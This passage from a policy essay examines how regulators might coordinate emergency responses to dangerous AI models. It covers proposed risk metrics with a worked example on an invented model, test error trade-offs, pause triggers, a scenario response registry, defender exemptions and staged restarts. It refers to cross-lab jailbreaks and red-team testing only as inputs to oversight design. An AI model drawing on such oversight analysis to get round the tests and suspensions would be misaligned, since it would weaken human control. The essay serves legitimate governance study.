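Here h is a tester's hours, ι is a weight for independence from the lab, and α is a weight for access. α is 1 for a tester with full access to the model's internals and 0.2 for one who can only send it ordinary requests.

The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) uses a standing set of tests to measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, how consistently a model behaves safely under attack and in long tasks. Mehta gives no formula for combining the test results.

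An invented research model, Model X, shows how the metrics work together:

| Metric | Calculation | Result | Line for the riskiest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECAR | 3 × 10^26 × 0.85 × 0.25 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Top risk tier starts at 5 × 10^25 |
| CRTH | 360 + 196 + 32 | 588 hours | At least 1,000 hours |
| ARS | Standing tests | 0.62 | At least 0.75 |

The best estimates of autonomy and reach are lower, 0.70 and 0.15, and would keep Model X out of the top tier. But its lab has disclosed only part of what the model can access, so the coordinator uses the cautious end of each range. Withholding information can therefore put a model in a higher tier. Testers logged 1,680 hours, but 1,200 of them came from the lab's own staff, whose independence weight is only 0.3. Because Model X falls short on both testing and robustness, the lab must stop it from changing software that feeds into live products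 until an independent audit. The lab also may not give it new users or tools.

Mehta proposes a Capability Surge Index to track the whole industry. It would measure how fast the combined ECAR of the most important labs has been rising, how many models have crossed danger thresholds, and how quickly models are improving at standard tasks for AI agents. As with the countercyclical buffer, officials would use the index as a public, non-binding guide to raising and lowering buffers.

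The coordinator would also look for risks that labs share. Warning signs would include the same kind of jailbreak working at two or more labs within a reporting period, or several labs crossing a danger line at about the same time. To find the causes, the coordinator would track what labs have in common, such as base models, training data, cloud providers, test suites and staff who move between them. It might have found links like the faulty test environment that Irregular provided to several labs. But if officials then tightened controls at every lab on the same day, the warning system would itself become a shared trigger.

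### Can anyone measure this?

Mehta's system is only a proposal, and its weights and thresholds are placeholders. Even in the invented example, the ranges for autonomy and reach allow an ECAR from 1.65 × 10^25 to 6.4 × 10^25. The threshold for the strictest tier falls within that nearly fourfold range.

A more basic problem is that autonomy and reach are measured relative to the industry's leader. If every lab's models became twice as autonomous in a year, each would keep the same A, and total ECAR would not change. The index's main measure could therefore miss a surge shared by all the labs, which it should detect. The danger-line crossings and the agent tests might catch the surge, but the index would then rely mostly on them.

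The red-team metric gives more credit for hours of testing than for discoveries. Model X is 412 weighted hours short of the minimum, and its lab could make up the difference with about 1,370 more hours of testing by its own staff. Mehta suggests discounting work that repeats earlier tests, which would help if officials could identify the repeated work. The robustness score depends on a common set of tests, so it has the weaknesses of any shared test.

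Mehta is candid about many of the limits:

- Auditors can't check a model's capability against a balance sheet, as they can a bank's capital.
- Nobody yet collects the data needed to measure links between labs, and banking took decades to build such a system.
- AI can change within weeks, leaving officials little time to judge.
- No institution can rescue the system if the buffers fail, as a central bank can by lending.
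- The proposed American agencies have no power to make labs report, and a government could misuse the information to spy on labs or coerce them.

The paper also raises the objection that such precise-looking numbers might give false assurance. It proposes treating the metrics as a first attempt and correcting them through exercises with simulated attacks and leaks. That is a reasonable case for testing the metrics, but not yet for using them to decide when labs must stop.

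### One test or several?

Some thresholds depend on a single test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a version of xAI's framework under which a model was acceptable if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry on an internal test. xAI planned to add others.

A second test helps with some errors and makes others worse. Suppose a rule suspends a whole class of models at every lab when the class fails one shared test. The test wrongly fails a safe class 10% of the time and misses a dangerous one 10% of the time. Officials then add an independent test with the same error rates and suspend the models only if they fail both. The chance of a false alarm falls to

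0.1 × 0.1 = 1%,

but the chance of a miss rises to

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%,

because either test can now let a dangerous class through.

False alarms fall by nine percentage points and misses rise by nine. If d is the chance that a class is dangerous, F the cost of a needless suspension and M the cost of a miss, the second test is worthwhile only if

(1 − d) × F > d × M.

If one class in twenty is dangerous, suspending models only when they fail both tests is the better rule only if a miss does less than 19 times as much harm as a needless suspension. A catastrophe would probably do far more harm than that, so officials would do better to suspend the models if they fail either test. This cuts misses to 1% but raises false alarms to 19%.

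These figures also assume that the tests' errors are independent. If each test fails a safe class 10% of the time, and half of those failures come from a shared flaw that makes both tests fail together, requiring two failures reduces the false-alarm rate only to about 5%.

### Automatic action or guided discretion?

A solar inverter disconnects in about a fifth of a second, too fast for anyone to approve each decision. Labs usually have at least minutes, and often days, to respond. That leaves time for someone to notice a faulty test, but also for executives to talk themselves out of a costly pause. xAI, for example, promised only that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if keeping it running would make a catastrophe more likely.

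Guided discretion works best for slow decisions such as setting buffers. During an attack, the damage may be done before anyone has time to give a public explanation.

A compromise is to start a short pause automatically and let people decide what happens next, much as OpenAI's security alert gives staff 30 minutes to show that an alarm is false. If the pause then ends by default, a dangerous model may restart because officials could not agree to extend it. Requiring somebody to lift the pause avoids this, but the pause may then continue after a false alarm because nobody wants the blame for ending it.

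### Everyone at once or in sequence?

Suppose five labs each handle a fifth of all requests to AI models. If one suspends its service and its users move to the other four, each of those must handle 25% more requests. If two suspend, the remaining three must each handle 67% more, and if three suspend, the last two must each handle 150% more. If each lab has 30% spare capacity, only one can safely suspend service at a time, which is the AI counterpart of the grid's 3 GW limit.

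Staggering the suspensions would keep most users on well-protected models. But if each lab took a week to check and repair its models before the next one began, the fifth lab would run a possibly dangerous model for four weeks. With so few labs, officials also can't spread the effect as evenly as Germany did across hundreds of thousands of solar systems. It might be better for the lab where testers found the danger to suspend its models first, while the others quickly check their own and stop if they find the same fault.

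A sequence is a poor choice for a race, since no lab would want to be the first to stop training.

### A register of planned responses

Officials can prevent harmful simultaneous responses only if they know what everyone intends to do. Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry to give them this information. An independent panel would write a set of emergency scenarios. Labs, cloud providers, government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure would each file a plan for every relevant scenario, stating what would make them act, what they would do, and what money and staff they would use. A public authority would compare the plans, point out gaps and overlaps, and test the plans in exercises.

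Suppose three labs plan to respond to any new jailbreak that works on several leading models by blocking all cybersecurity requests until they have a fix. A hospital group and a power company plan to use those labs' models to investigate any attack. Each plan is sensible, but together they would leave the hospitals and the power company without help during an attack. An authority that saw all five plans could ask the labs to keep a service open for approved defenders, or ask the hospitals to prepare a model they could run themselves.

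Mengesha is more concerned with missing, duplicated or incompatible plans than with responses that amplify a danger, but the same comparison could reveal both. It could also show when several organisations rely on the same backup. For instance, if four labs planned to move urgent work to the same cloud provider, the provider might have room for only some of them.

The scenarios could be shared widely, with access to the plans limited. If every lab saw every plan, the labs might copy one another and become more alike, as Daníelsson and colleagues feared would happen if banks' positions were published. But if labs would pause only together, each needs to know what its rivals will do.

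Mengesha suggests discouraging empty promises by rewarding good plans with lighter regulation or access to public computing power. Organisations might also post a bond and lose it if their declared trigger fired and they did not act. This penalty would make a plan more credible, but it could punish a lab for not acting after it saw that all its rivals had already stopped. The bond would need an exception for labs that the authority had asked to wait.

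The registry is also untried. Mengesha warns that it might cover the wrong scenarios, give false confidence, or fill up with plans that organisations can't or won't carry out. Labs may also want to keep their intentions vague so they stay free to bargain. Still, a basic version would need only a few scenarios, some willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises, so it would be much easier to try than Mehta's system.

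### Which services stay available to defenders?

Exempting defenders would avoid the problem Hugging Face had in July 2026, when models' safeguards blocked its investigation. Toh and Jain observe that existing thresholds mostly cover what developers must do and hardly address who may use a dangerous ability.

Labs have begun to fill this gap themselves. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access for security professionals who pass its checks, while its general models still block most cybersecurity work. These users accept closer monitoring in return for fewer filters, according to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for organisations that protect essential services, some of which might not otherwise be able to afford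 it.

These programmes would help during a suspension only if the rule let them continue. But every exemption leaves accounts active that attackers could steal. If 100 organisations kept access and each had an independent 1% chance of losing control of an account during the suspension, the chance of at least one loss would be 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. With 20 organisations it would be 18%, but more defenders would be left without help. Monitoring reduces the damage from a stolen account, but exempting more organisations would still make a theft more likely.

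### How does the response end?

A response can end on a fixed date, when models pass a test, or when an official decides. As with training pauses, a fixed date lets all the labs resume at the same time, while testing each lab's own models lets them resume at different times unless they are all waiting for the same fix. An official can consider unexpected facts but will face pressure from companies losing money.

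A rule also needs to avoid rapid switching. Under the German scheme, a staggered inverter could reconnect only after the frequency had fallen back to that inverter's cut-off and at least 30 more seconds had passed. If an AI model's danger score varies by a few points between tests, officials might require a suspension at 50 but allow a return only below 45. The gap would reduce switching but keep some safe models offline for longer. Coordinated pausing similarly includes a harder test for restarting than for stopping.

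The best combination of choices depends on what happens when another actor joins the response:

| Design choice | If each extra response adds to the danger | If each extra response reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Gradual steps | A clear line that all can see |
| Measure | Averages, with an override for sudden jumps | Latest reading, so that nobody gets far ahead |
| Tests | Require agreement between independent tests, unless a miss would be catastrophic | Let one credible alarm stop everyone |
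| Decision | People can narrow or halt the response | Binding rules, so that labs can trust one another |
| Timing | In sequence | Together |
| Defenders | Keep vetted services open | Seldom an issue in a training pause, since existing models keep running |
| Ending | Each actor returns separately | A shared condition, then a gradual restart |

### Rebuilding a suspension rule

The rule that suspends models everywhere when they fail a single shared test can be improved in stages. Requiring two failed tests cut false alarms but nearly doubled misses. A graded response, in which labs restrict models' most dangerous functions if they fail one test and suspend them if they fail both, recovers most of that loss.

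| Result of two independent tests | Response | If the models are safe | If the models are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass both | None | 81% | 1% |
| Fail one | Restrictions | 18% | 18% |
| Fail both | Suspension | 1% | 81% |

Suppose restrictions prevent 70% of the harm that a full suspension would prevent and cause 20% of the disruption it would cause. With dangerous models, the expected share of harm that is not prevented is 1% + 18% × 0.3, or 6.4%. With safe models, the expected disruption is 1% + 18% × 0.2, or 4.6% of the disruption from a full suspension. Both figures were 10% under the original rule. The graded version does better on both measures as long as restrictions prevent more than half the harm and cause less than half the disruption.

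Officials then exempt vetted defenders and restore service to ordinary users in stages. A tenth of ordinary users get the service back immediately after the repair, half have it after a week, and all have it after two. If the repair is faulty and the fault shows within a week, it affects a tenth of these users instead of all of them. If the repair works, the average user has waited an extra 1.4 weeks unnecessarily.

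Each addition has a price:

| Addition | Speed | Credibility | Openness to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second test | Suspension waits for the slower result | Labs can dispute a split result | A lab avoids suspension by beating either test |
| Graded response | Officials may lose time on the milder step | Labs may doubt that suspension will ever follow | Labs can lobby for weak restrictions |
| Defender exemption | Vetting has to happen before the crisis | The rule looks weaker if big customers keep access | Attackers can steal or fake a defender's account |
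| Staged return | Safe models come back later | Rivals may suspect one another of skipping stages | Labs can compete for an early place |

The graded response seems the most worthwhile change, because it needs only modest assumptions to do better than the original rule on both types of error. The exemption is worth adding if labs vet defenders in advance and monitor their accounts. The staged return makes most sense when people can detect a failed repair quickly, since a fault that takes months to appear would still reach everyone before anyone noticed it.

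These measures take time to prepare. Germany needed at least six years to change settings, even though most of the changes required only new software or a visit from an installer. Officials overseeing AI labs would have far fewer parties to deal with, but they would first have to build a second test, choose the restrictions and vet the defenders. A government that started only after a serious incident would probably have time for only a crude version, with one test and one response for everyone.
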